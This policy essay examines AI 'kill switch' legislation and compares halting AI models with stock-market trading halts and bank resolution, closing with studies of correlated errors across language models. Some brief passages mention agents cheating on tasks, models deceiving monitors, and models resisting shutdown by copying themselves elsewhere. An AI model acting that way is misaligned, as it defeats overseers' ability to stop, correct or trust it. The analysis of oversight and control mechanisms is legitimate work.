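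The loss-of-control category is much vaguer. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes it as a risky action that the developer did not intend. The bill's wording is broader, covering any unintended goal and requiring no damage. An agent that cheats on an ordinary office task could qualify, and in Gray Swan's tests even the most honest agent cheated in 0.8% of runs. If a company's agents cheated at that rate on a million tasks a day, it would have 8,000 possible daily incidents to report. DHS would need to ignore nearly all of them, which would give it wide discretion over which company to act against. Roll Call reported that CISA would write rules on which incidents count, but the bill lets the agency revise only the definitions of companies and systems.

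That discretion creates a risk of political misuse, which some observers already suspected in June. The bill's appeals process offers some protection. Perez proposes more, including written reasons, automatic expiry unless officials show the order is still necessary, and stated conditions for resuming service.

Other people might misuse the switch too. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues that mandatory switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s US encryption device that gave the government a way to unlock users' communications, and critics feared others would exploit it. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Kill Switch Act doesn't give officials a direct connection to a company's models, so an attacker who broke into DHS could not turn them off directly. But the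 attacker could send a forged order, and a company facing penalties of $20 million a day might obey before checking it. Perez therefore argues that companies must be able to authenticate a stop command, and that the agent being stopped must not be able to interfere with the mechanism.

A genuine order could also do harm. A *Washington Examiner* opinion piece makes this objection in its headline, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). Cutting off a model without warning while it is helping to run a hospital or an electricity grid could be worse than leaving it on for another hour. The bill requires DHS to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on companies' controls. When DHS issues an order, the response must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't explicitly require DHS to weigh the damage from stopping the model.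 Adding that requirement would be an easy improvement.

Halting a model would also do less harm if essential services could manage without it. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, enough to assess patients, authorize payments or supply water. A backup model could help provide that minimum, but a manual procedure would still work if the backup failed too.

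According to Semafor, capable models may also resist being switched off, for example by copying themselves elsewhere. The bill makes sabotage of a shutdown grounds for an order, but an order to the developer does little if the model is already running on someone else's machines. This is a reason to build controls the model can't reach and to use them early. The bill only partly helps with early use, because DHS must wait for an incident.

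An agent can also keep going without intending to resist. Perez notes that an agent's program and the model directing it usually run on different companies' servers. Stopping the model leaves the program running, and commands already sent may still take effect. If the program has a router with a backup, it could send the task to another model, and the harmful activity would continue. Perez found no law that provides for stopping an agent at several of these points at once.

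### Should businesses prepare to switch?

The research firm Gartner responded to the bill by telling businesses to prepare for sudden shutdowns. Gartner's *The U.S. Kill Switch Act Demands Vendor-Agnostic Agentic AI* recommends that businesses connect their agents to models through a software layer they control, rather than directly to one vendor's API, so that they can replace "Model A" with "Model B" or fall back to an open-source model on their own servers.

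For the incidents the bill covers, this advice mostly makes the law easier to use. If a model deceives its monitors, DHS would want a company to move its customer-service desk off that model. If most customers can do this, DHS can order a halt earlier and on weaker evidence, though that could also tempt it to order too many.

Gartner's advice to keep a backup model would undermine a halt if the backup was dangerous in the same way. A later order would also be much harder to enforce against a business that had moved to an open-weight model on its own servers. But the AI Kill Switch Act is already weak against dangers that models share, whether or not businesses follow the advice. Keeping businesses dependent on one vendor would make halts more disruptive without giving DHS any power over the other models.

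A business could also use the software layer that Gartner recommends as its own off switch, since software that redirects an agent's requests can block them too. Gartner expects clients and insurers to ask companies whether they could stop a vendor's model that went rogue, and TechTarget reports that some customers are already adding similar provisions to their contracts.

A business needs to know why a model was shut down before it can decide whether to redirect an agent to a backup model or stop it. The bill requires the developer to tell users about an order and its likely effect on them, but not the reason for it. If the notice described the fault, customers could check their backup model for the same fault before switching.

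## Trading halts when a share trades on many exchanges

None of the laws described above lets an official stop several competing models with one order. US stock markets have had a comparable way to halt trading across exchanges since 1988. A company lists its shares on one exchange, such as the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), but investors can trade them on many other exchanges and on private trading systems. Software sends each buy or sell order to the venue with the best price, much as a router picks a host for an AI model. If only one exchange stops trading, orders can go to the others.

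A trading halt temporarily stops people from buying and selling. A circuit breaker is a halt that starts automatically when prices move by a set amount, usually downwards. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much. In a panic, sellers can arrive so much faster than buyers that liquidity disappears and the price collapses. A pause gives buyers time to arrive and everyone time to find out whether the fall reflects real news or a malfunction.

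US exchanges adopted circuit breakers after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost 22.6% in a day. The official inquiry into that crash preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", as quoted in the exchanges' own review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Moser (1990), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, noted that the people who set earlier halt policies had private interests in the decision and did not have to consider losses outside their own market. AI developers that write their own halt policies are in a similar position.

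### The rush to trade before a halt

In *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), Subrahmanyam modelled how traders behave when they know trading may halt. Normally they spread a large order over time, because selling a lot at once pushes down the price they receive. The threat of a halt gives them a reason to trade earlier.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a fund has to sell a block of shares today, and selling it all at once would cost $100,000 in lower prices. If the cost rises with the square of the amount sold, each half costs $25,000, so selling in two stages costs only $50,000. But a halt before the second stage would leave the fund holding shares it needed to sell, at a loss of, say, $400,000. If *p* is the chance of a halt, the expected cost of selling in two stages is:

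$25,000 + (1 − *p*) × $25,000 + *p* × $400,000 = $50,000 + *p* × $375,000

Once *p* is above about 13%, this exceeds $100,000 and the fund does better by selling everything immediately. This pushes the price closer to the trigger, which gives other funds a reason to sell early too. A circuit breaker can therefore cause some of the turbulence it was meant to prevent. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a review published by the UK government, calls this the "magnet effect".

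Subrahmanyam then added a second market. Most trading takes place on a "dominant" market and the rest on a smaller "satellite". Although a halt closes both, some traders still move to the satellite before the halt. Intuitively, someone who can't safely spread an order over time can still spread it over two markets. Price swings and liquidity then decrease on the dominant market and increase on the satellite. An official who watched only the dominant market would see smaller price swings and might wrongly conclude that the circuit breaker had calmed trading overall.

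The model is relevant to designing a common halt for AI because a known trigger can change what people do before the halt starts, even if the halt covers every provider. For example, users might download an open-weight model when they expect hosts to delist it, or an attacker might attack sooner.

### Whether traders really move

The UK review notes that circuit breakers go off too rarely for reliable tests of how well they work. Halts in single shares are more common and provide better data on whether trading moves to other venues. In *Coordination of Circuit Breakers?*, Clapham, Gomber and Panz studied 2,337 interruptions on the German exchange Deutsche Börse. They found no evidence that volatility spread to other venues. Those venues could keep trading the same shares, but their volume fell significantly during the interruptions. Deutsche Börse's share of trading rose sharply, which was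 possible because its interruptions are short auctions that end with the exchange matching orders.

*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020), a study from the EU's securities regulator, examined trading halts from April to December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 shares and other financial instruments. It found that satellite markets that stayed open during a halt on the main market had a "hidden" circuit breaker. Traders on a small venue probably rely on the main exchange's prices to judge what a share is worth, and don't want to trade without them.

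These results contradict the simple expectation that trading will continue on other exchanges when one exchange stops. They don't directly test Subrahmanyam's two-market model, which concerns what happens before a halt that closes both markets.

The EU study also found that prices were less volatile after halts, but that is weak evidence that halts calm markets. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, a study of US halts in single shares, found that the surge in volatility around an extreme price move gradually fades, so some of the calm might have come without a halt. *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers*, by Brugler, Linton and colleagues, makes a better comparison. It uses London Stock Exchange data to compare how other shares respond to a halt with how they respond to a price move almost large enough to trigger one. The few AI halts of 2026 don't offer a comparison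 group like that.

Traders did switch products in March 2020, when the halted one had a very good substitute. Investors can bet on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, through a futures contract called the E-mini or a fund called SPY. Overnight rules stopped the E-mini from falling by more than 5%, while SPY kept trading at lower prices. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, reports that many investors used SPY to protect themselves instead, though some were unable to. When the limit ended, the E-mini's price moved to the level implied by SPY every time, so the limit had hidden part of the fall without preventing it.

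SPY could replace the E-mini because it had enough buyers and sellers to set a price by itself, which a small German venue may not have. AI models are more like SPY, since GPT-5.5 answers questions just as well when Claude is off. Users therefore have more reason to switch than the German traders had.

### Uncoordinated pauses on 6 May 2010

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, reports in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010) that the Dow was down 3.9% on the day at 2:42 p.m. and 9.16% five minutes later. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading because it required a 10% fall, and that trigger did not apply after 2:30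 p.m. anyway.

Some exchanges had their own ways of slowing trading. When a share's price moved far enough, NYSE switched from automatic trading to a slower manual auction so that a dealer could look for more buyers. Meanwhile, other venues were allowed to bypass NYSE's price. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), trading may therefore have slowed in one place "while continuing as normal in another".

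Some sell orders reached venues with almost no real buyers. Dealers there were formally required to quote a price, so they had posted "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent, that they never expected anyone to accept. Bids for the consulting company Accenture fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. Procter & Gamble fell from over $60 to $39.37 in about three and a half minutes, then recovered in about a minute. The exchanges later cancelled trades in 326 securities, including 7,416 trades at five cents a share or less.

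Critics said NYSE's pauses made the crash worse by sending orders to other venues. Defenders said the pauses attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The preliminary report did not settle the question, but NYSE's pauses can't be the whole explanation. About 70% of the securities with cancelled trades were exchange-traded funds (baskets of shares or bonds that trade like a single share), and nearly all such funds were listed on NYSE Arca, a sister exchange.

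An exchange normally has to send an order to whichever exchange shows the best price, but it may skip an exchange that repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Minutes before the crash, two exchanges used this exception to bypass NYSE Arca, which denied having had problems that justified it. Their orders could then miss buyers on NYSE Arca. AI routers use health checks in much the same way to avoid slow providers. This makes sense for each user, but if many do it at once, they may lose capacity that the whole market needs.

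At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange CME automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and its price then rebounded. More than two minutes later, Accenture shares fell to one cent. Even if the pause helped the futures market, it did not protect individual shares on other exchanges.

### How one halt came to bind every exchange

Within two weeks the exchanges proposed a common rule. If the price of an S&P 500 share moved by more than 10% in five minutes, trading in it would pause for five minutes on every US market. Price bands later replaced this rule. They prevent trades too far from a share's recent price, and trading pauses if the price stays stuck at the edge of its band.

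WatersTechnology's *NYSE Retiring LRP Ahead of Limit Measures* reports that NYSE gave up its own pauses as the bands came in, although it believed the pauses worked and had used them as a selling point. Traders could not avoid the common rule by switching exchanges, as they could with NYSE's pauses.

The exchange that lists a share has the authority to halt it everywhere. In a market-wide halt, for example, each listing exchange sends a message for every share it lists to the market's shared data feeds, and all venues stop trading. When the halt ends, it sends another message to resume. Other exchanges effectively wait for the listing exchange to reopen, because they need new price bands before they can trade the share.

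This arrangement can also spread mistakes. On 31 March 2015, according to the SEC, NYSE Arca wrongly halted 134 of the securities it listed, which stopped trading in them on all exchanges. The exchange lifted the halt after about 20 minutes but needed about two more hours to resume its own trading.

### The NYSE outage of 8 July 2015

A technical failure at one exchange does not require the others to stop. On 8 July 2015, NYSE and its sister exchange NYSE American suspended trading for about three and a half hours, more than half of the regular trading day, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions NYSE, American and Arca Exchanges*. The law firm A&O Shearman says growing connection problems eventually cut customers off from prices for most of the shares traded there. The fault was in the exchanges' systems and gave no reason to stop trading the shares themselves, so trading continued elsewhere.

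The outage could still have cost NYSE's members money, because some of their discounts depended on how much they traded on NYSE compared with the whole market. In a filing published by the SEC (2015), NYSE proposed leaving 8 July out of the calculation. If a member traded evenly across July's 22 trading days, the lost hours would have cut its NYSE volume for the month by about 2.5%, possibly enough to miss a discount.

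The other exchanges substituted effectively for NYSE, but regulators still expected it to have backups. A&O Shearman explains that exchanges must plan to resume critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption, and trading by the next business day. In 2018, NYSE and two affiliated exchanges agreed to pay $14 million to settle charges from five investigations, which covered the outage and the mistaken halt at NYSE Arca. The SEC (2018) said the case included its first charge under these technology rules.

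Under US rules, a fault at one exchange stops trading only on that exchange, so customers can go elsewhere. But if the price of a share becomes disorderly, trading in it can stop everywhere, because sending orders to another exchange could make the problem worse. Rules for halting AI models should similarly distinguish dangers specific to one model from dangers that models share.

### The market-wide halts of March 2020

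A market-wide crash can stop trading in every share. The exchanges took 24 years to reach the current thresholds. In 1988 they set the triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, about 12% and 19%. By October 1997 they had raised the first trigger to 350 points, but the Dow had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.54%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall stopped trading for half an hour, and a further 200-point fall stopped it for the rest of the day.

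The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998, starting at 10%, and lowered the thresholds after the flash crash. Since 2012, a fall in the S&P 500 of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close has stopped trading for 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. Thresholds in AI law could become outdated as the old point triggers did. The AI Kill Switch Act's test of $100 million in computing costs, for example, would cover fewer systems as computing gets cheaper, unless regulators updated it.

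The 7% threshold stopped trading four times in March 2020, as fear of COVID-19 spread.

| Date | S&P 500 down 7% | Reopening began | Lowest point of the day | Change at close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

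A computer system checked the index every second and sent an alert when the index crossed the threshold. The listing exchanges then halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and options exchanges halted trading in about 900,000 series of contracts based on them. Every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

The futures market was slower to stop. CME did not receive the stock exchanges' data feed, so its staff joined a conference call and halted trading manually when they heard the announcement. They were about a minute late each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the gap. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the four halts, but CME cancelled none. CME later widened its overnight limit from 5% to 7% to match the stock market's first threshold.

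The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Volatility subsided after trading resumed, but nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. The group was also partly judging its own work, since its members represented the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, and large trading and investment firms advised it.

Its evidence against a magnet effect is also thin. The magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt, but the group argued that the fall was not especially tied to the 7% threshold because the index fell well past it after trading resumed. The index fell by at least 6% on only five days that month, and on four of them it reached 7%. On 16 March it did so one second after the market opened, so traders had little time to rush. Five days of American data are too few to settle the question, and an advisory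 panel had warned in 2016 that selling in China seemed to intensify as prices approached a 7% limit.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

A model hosted by several companies is the closest parallel to a share that trades on several exchanges. If one host stopped serving the model, routers could move users to another. The developer could prevent this by issuing a withdrawal notice that every host and router had agreed in advance to obey, like a listing exchange's halt message. However, a forged or mistaken notice would stop the model everywhere.

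Switching from one model to another is more like selling one company's shares and buying another's. If several models share a dangerous ability, a better parallel is the market-wide circuit breaker, which stops all trading at once. It works because everyone has agreed on the trigger and a computer can detect within a second whether the market has reached it. Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) separately describes officials' discretionary powers to stop trading, but the March halts did not depend on those powers.

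No equivalent number exists for the danger of AI models. AISI runs its simulated network attacks on models without their safeguards, so the results don't measure the danger of the public versions. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks produces a number, but people have to judge how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools. Developers could dispute that judgement while keeping their models online. Even if they agreed to a joint pause in advance, they would need a way to settle these disputes quickly.

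U.S. stock exchanges also share a regulator, the SEC, which can approve one set of rules for all of them and punish an exchange that breaks the rules. Even so, the U.S. futures market, which has a different regulator, halted trading a minute late in 2020, after more than thirty years of experience with circuit breakers. AI providers operate under many governments, some hostile to one another, and open-weight models can run on private machines that receive no halt message.

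A short halt can also solve more of the underlying problem in trading than it can with a dangerous model. Buyers may return within minutes, and exchanges can cancel some of the worst trades afterwards. A dangerous model is still dangerous after 15 minutes unless somebody has repaired it or improved its safeguards, and nobody can undo a cyberattack that has already happened.

Regular share trading in the United States lasts only six and a half hours a day, so investors are used to waiting. Many businesses expect AI to be available around the clock, so stopping all the leading models for even 15 minutes could disrupt services in a way that an equally long stock market halt would not.

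## Financial supervisors and reliance on a few AI suppliers

Bank supervisors have faced the problem of how to stop a firm that many others depend on. In 2008 governments rescued failing firms partly because nobody else could take over their work in time. Supervisors have since tried to make banks, and more recently banks' technology suppliers, easier to do without. Their experience is the strongest argument that redundancy helps people control a dangerous model, because officials hesitate to switch off something that has no substitute.

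### Too big to fail

A firm is "too big to fail" if closing it would do so much damage that the authorities feel they have to rescue it. The damage depends partly on the firm's size and partly on whether rivals can take over its work. In November 1985 a software fault at the Bank of New York left it paying for US government bonds that it couldn't deliver to buyers. It was not the country's largest bank, but it handled a big share of that market and no rival could take over its work by the evening. The Federal Reserve lent it more than $20 billion overnight.

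In September 2008 the US authorities let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt with no workable plan for keeping its services running. Markets seized up, and a day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. AIG had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage-linked investments, and nobody else would have sold them the same protection during the panic. Closing AIG would have hurt the banks the authorities were trying to save, so they could hardly threaten to do it.

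A firm in this position also has less reason to be careful. If lenders expect it to be rescued, they charge it less interest, so its managers can take bigger risks cheaply. An AI developer might skimp on safety for the same reason if it knew no government would dare to switch off its model.

After the crisis, supervisors began to measure how hard a bank would be to replace. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In 2009 it and two other international bodies proposed judging a bank's importance to the financial system by its size, its connections and its substitutability. In 2011 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, added complexity and cross-border activity to these three criteria and combined all five, equally weighted, into a score. The substitutability category measures how many payments a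 bank handles, how many assets it looks after for other investors, and how much it helps companies and governments sell shares and bonds. Banks with higher total scores have to hold more capital.

The AI Kill Switch Act has no such measure. It selects companies by revenue and the cost of developing their systems, so it could miss a small developer whose specialised model runs in most of a country's hospitals.

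### Closing a bank while its services continue

Supervisors also wanted to be able to close a bank that scored highly. In 2011 the FSB adopted a standard under which countries should be able to close a failing bank without severe disruption or taxpayer losses, while protecting the functions the economy needs.

A bank's resolution plan starts by listing the services that other people can't do without, such as payments. It then traces what each service needs to keep running, including staff, software and suppliers' contracts, and sets out who would take over. If the bank fails, the authorities can sell the services to a healthy bank, move them to a temporary "bridge bank" until they find a buyer, or keep the bank's operations together and impose the losses on its shareholders and lenders. The owners lose their investment, but customers can keep using their cards.

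In March 2023 US authorities closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday and soon moved its deposits to a bridge bank. By Monday morning the Bank of England had sold Silicon Valley Bank's UK arm to HSBC for £1. US authorities still guaranteed deposits above the normal insurance limit because they feared runs on other banks.

The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but chose not to use it because they feared it would set off a wider crisis. Instead, they arranged a takeover by UBS with state support. A plan for replacing a firm makes closing it easier, but officials may still be afraid to close it. The takeover also left Switzerland with one giant bank instead of two, so UBS will be harder to replace than Credit Suisse was.

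### A model that hospitals cannot do without

Suppose most of a country's hospitals use one model to sort emergency cases, and an official learns that the model may have a dangerous fault. Suppose also that leaving it on would do $1 billion of harm if the fault is real, and that switching it off would cost $500 million because the hospitals have no substitute. The official should then halt the model only if the fault is at least 50% likely.

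If a sound backup can take over 90% of the work, the halt costs $50 million and is worth ordering even when the chance of a fault is only 5%. The official can then act on an early warning instead of waiting for proof, and the developer knows this. This is the strongest argument for redundancy, and it would apply equally to a model inside a payment system.

This argument depends on the backup being sound. If the backup has the same fault, the harm continues there when the work moves, and the threshold goes back up to 50%, which follows from the arithmetic at the start. Officials may also pay more attention to visible disruption than to harm that continues less visibly on another system, in which case they would halt the model readily but achieve very little.

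Keeping services running is harder when a dangerous AI model is halted than when a bank fails. A bank usually fails because of its debts and bad investments, which the authorities can separate from its payment system. The same staff can then run the same computers under a new owner. A model's useful answers and its dangerous behaviour come from the same parameters, so selling the model to a better-run company wouldn't remove the danger. Services that relied on the model would have to switch to a different one or continue without AI.

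### What the Financial Stability Board found

In *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Financial Stability Board named dependence on a few suppliers as one of four AI-related weaknesses that could threaten the financial system. The others were similar behaviour across markets, cyberattacks, and poor control of models and data. Financial firms depended on outside suppliers for chips, cloud computing and models, since training a large language model from scratch costs too much for most of them.

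The FSB expected high training costs, scarce chips and big technology companies' investments in AI laboratories to increase concentration among model suppliers, though better open models, cheaper chips and demand for specialised models could reduce it. The effect of this concentration would depend on how widely financial firms used AI, how critical the services were and how easily firms could replace them, but the FSB did not have enough data to assess this. It did find that banks could become dependent in a less obvious way, because many banks that maintain their payment and lending software with the same few code-writing tools would share those tools' weaknesses.

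For *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asked its members what they were tracking about AI use in finance. It received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many authorities asked firms about their AI suppliers, but only a few asked how critical the services were. The FSB found little evidence that anyone was studying in depth how easily firms could replace those services.

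The best figures came from surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers implemented 33% of AI uses in UK finance in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three model suppliers that firms named most often accounted for 44% of all mentions, up from 18%. However, firms rated only about 16% of the outside-supplied uses as highly material. Few UK firms would therefore have called an AI supplier indispensable in 2024, although the suppliers were becoming more concentrated.

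The FSB's case study on generative AI suggests indicators that supervisors could collect.

| What the supervisor needs to know | Some of the FSB's suggested indicators |
|---|---|
| Criticality: would losing the service endanger a firm or its vital operations? | Registers of critical AI services; AI suppliers named in firms' recovery and resolution plans |
| Concentration: do many firms rely on the same suppliers? | Critical services that depend on one supplier or closely connected ones; market shares in models, chips, cloud computing and data |
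| Substitutability: could firms switch? | Relative cost and performance; cost and time of switching; number of competitive suppliers; use of vertically integrated systems |
| Systemic importance: how much of the sector would suffer? | Number of systemically important firms, and share of the sector's assets, that rely on outside AI for critical operations |

An official planning a halt would want the same information. If the register showed that three payment companies relied on one model and needed six months to replace it, the official would know to start with a milder restriction. Outages also provide some evidence of what a halt would do, because they are short, unplanned halts. The FSB cites a working paper that found an association between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices.

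However, the FSB warns that a firm with too many suppliers may have systems too complex to manage well, and says that relying on one capable supplier can sometimes make a firm more resilient.

By August 2026 the FSB's most immediate concern about advanced AI was cyberattacks. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. According to *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), he asked governments to support the safe and responsible release and deployment of models as a priority. He asked financial firms to prepare to recover from attacks and to make sure that critical technology suppliers were resilient. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) adds that firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal" (computers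 with nothing installed).

Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey also said many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his warning that AI-driven cyber risk could undermine confidence in markets, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers". His requests to governments and firms complement each other, because a government can restrict a model sooner if its banks can manage without it.

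### Exit plans and direct oversight

The EU already requires some of this preparation. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers financial firms' suppliers of digital services in general. A model that a bank uses through an API would normally count as a digital service.

Before a firm hires a supplier for a critical or important function, it must consider whether it could easily replace that supplier and whether it already relies on the same company for other services. It must also have an exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house without interrupting business. The firm must test the plan and review it periodically.

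DORA also requires contracts for these functions to include a transition period, during which the old supplier keeps providing the service. That makes sense when a bank chooses to change suppliers, but it would be useless in an emergency halt like the one in June 2026, which took effect within hours. A plan that takes six months to carry out may satisfy a bank's lawyers and still leave the bank without a working replacement the day after a halt.

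EU authorities directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. One criterion for designation is how hard a supplier would be to replace. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate with their inquiries, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of $65 billion, that is at most about $1.8 million a day.

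Under DORA, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of a critical supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risks. They must give the firms time to carry out their exit plans. This supports the case for redundancy, because an authority that wants to suspend a service needs firms to have an alternative. However, the order would apply only to financial firms, so other users, such as hospitals or hackers, could keep using the service.

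The UK has had rules for "critical third parties" since January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The supplier then has to map what its services depend on, test them against severe but plausible disruptions, report serious incidents and prepare for the possible end of a service. If it breaks the rules, regulators can restrict or ban its services to financial firms.

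The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, expects their exit plans to cover both an orderly change of supplier and a "stressed exit", when a supplier fails suddenly. A safety halt would require something much closer to a stressed exit.

### When everyone chooses the same backup

Rules for individual firms can make each firm safer while making the whole sector more fragile. In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), the economist Andrew Haldane and the ecologist Robert May described how this happened to banks. Before the 2008 crisis, banks diversified to reduce their risks, but many moved into the same kinds of investment, borrowed in the same markets and measured their risks with the same kind of model. As each bank's holdings became more varied, the banks became more alike, so one shock could hurt all of them.

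An invented example shows how diversification can do this. Two banks can invest in two unrelated assets. In a given year, each asset has a 10% chance of losing 20% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 50%. A bank fails if its investments lose 15% or more of their value.

If each bank buys a different asset, each has an 11% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 11% × 11%, or about 1.2%. If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two assets, it survives a 20% fall in one of them, because it loses only 10% overall. It fails only if one asset loses half its value or both assets lose 20%, which has a probability of about 3%. Splitting the money therefore cuts each bank's chance of failing from 11% to about 3%. But because the banks now hold the same investments, they always fail together, so the chance of losing both rises from about 1.2% to about 3%.

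AI customers could repeat this pattern. If every bank follows the advice to keep a second supplier, and they all choose the same two models, each bank can survive losing either one. But the whole sector then depends on the two models not failing together, and on each having enough capacity to serve the other's customers.

Researchers call widespread reliance on the same or similar algorithms "algorithmic monoculture". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically that employers who all use one algorithm can make worse hiring decisions overall than if each had used a less accurate alternative, because they lose the benefit of making different mistakes.

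Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated such a market with real CVs and job descriptions. Up to 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, so using different models did not come close to producing independent decisions. Monoculture may not be bad for applicants on average, however. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Peng and Garg, who argue that about as many people get jobs under monoculture and that those with offers have more employers to choose from.

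### How often different models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues also measured shared errors directly, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

In the larger collection, pairs of models agreed on 42% of these questions, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller one, they agreed on 60%, compared with 33% at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In the smaller collection, two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise comparable models from different companies. A customer who changes supplier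 therefore gets less variety than they might expect from a different company, and the variety may shrink further as models improve.

Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict because some wrong answers are tempting to any reader. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, five times each, and for each pair of models used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs still averaged about 0.14 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means the maximum possible.

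Tieman and Markou then looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They compressed the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions, as a computer does to make a zip file. If two models' answers compressed together take up little more space than one model's answers alone, the models share patterns. After correcting for the mix of characters, Tieman and Markou found that the least similar group of pairs scored 0.086 for shared errors and the most similar group scored 0.167. So a company could probably choose a better backup by measuring how much models differ than by counting suppliers. But Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether a system built from dissimilar models is more reliable.

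Studies of professional work have found similar results, though some are small. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult cases from real patients. Pairs of systems both passed or both failed a case 74.4% of the time, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. On 9 of 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture, so a hospital that switched from one of them to another would still have missed it.

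*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model answered correctly.

The measured overlap can depend heavily on how researchers mark the answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared systems from six laboratories on 41 items. The correlation between two laboratories' results averaged 0.43 under the original marking and 0.21 after a provisional review. Suppose a main model and its backup each fail on 10% of tasks. If their failures were independent, the backup would succeed on 90% of the tasks the main model got wrong. With a correlation of 0.21, it would succeed on about 71%, and with 0.43, about 51%. A backup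 is worth having even at 51%, but a plan that assumes 90% is too optimistic.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that, in a small sample, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models sometimes gave the same wrong answer, and each gave it consistently when asked repeatedly. When one supplier's model is used to check another's, agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right, as is the consistency of either model.

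*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested agents on series of tasks and found that when either of two copies of one model failed, both failed 90.0% of the time. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the overlap in failures in all six comparisons. Using a model from a different company had no measurable further benefit. One of the replacements was also a weaker model, so it was unclear how much of the effect came from using a different model.

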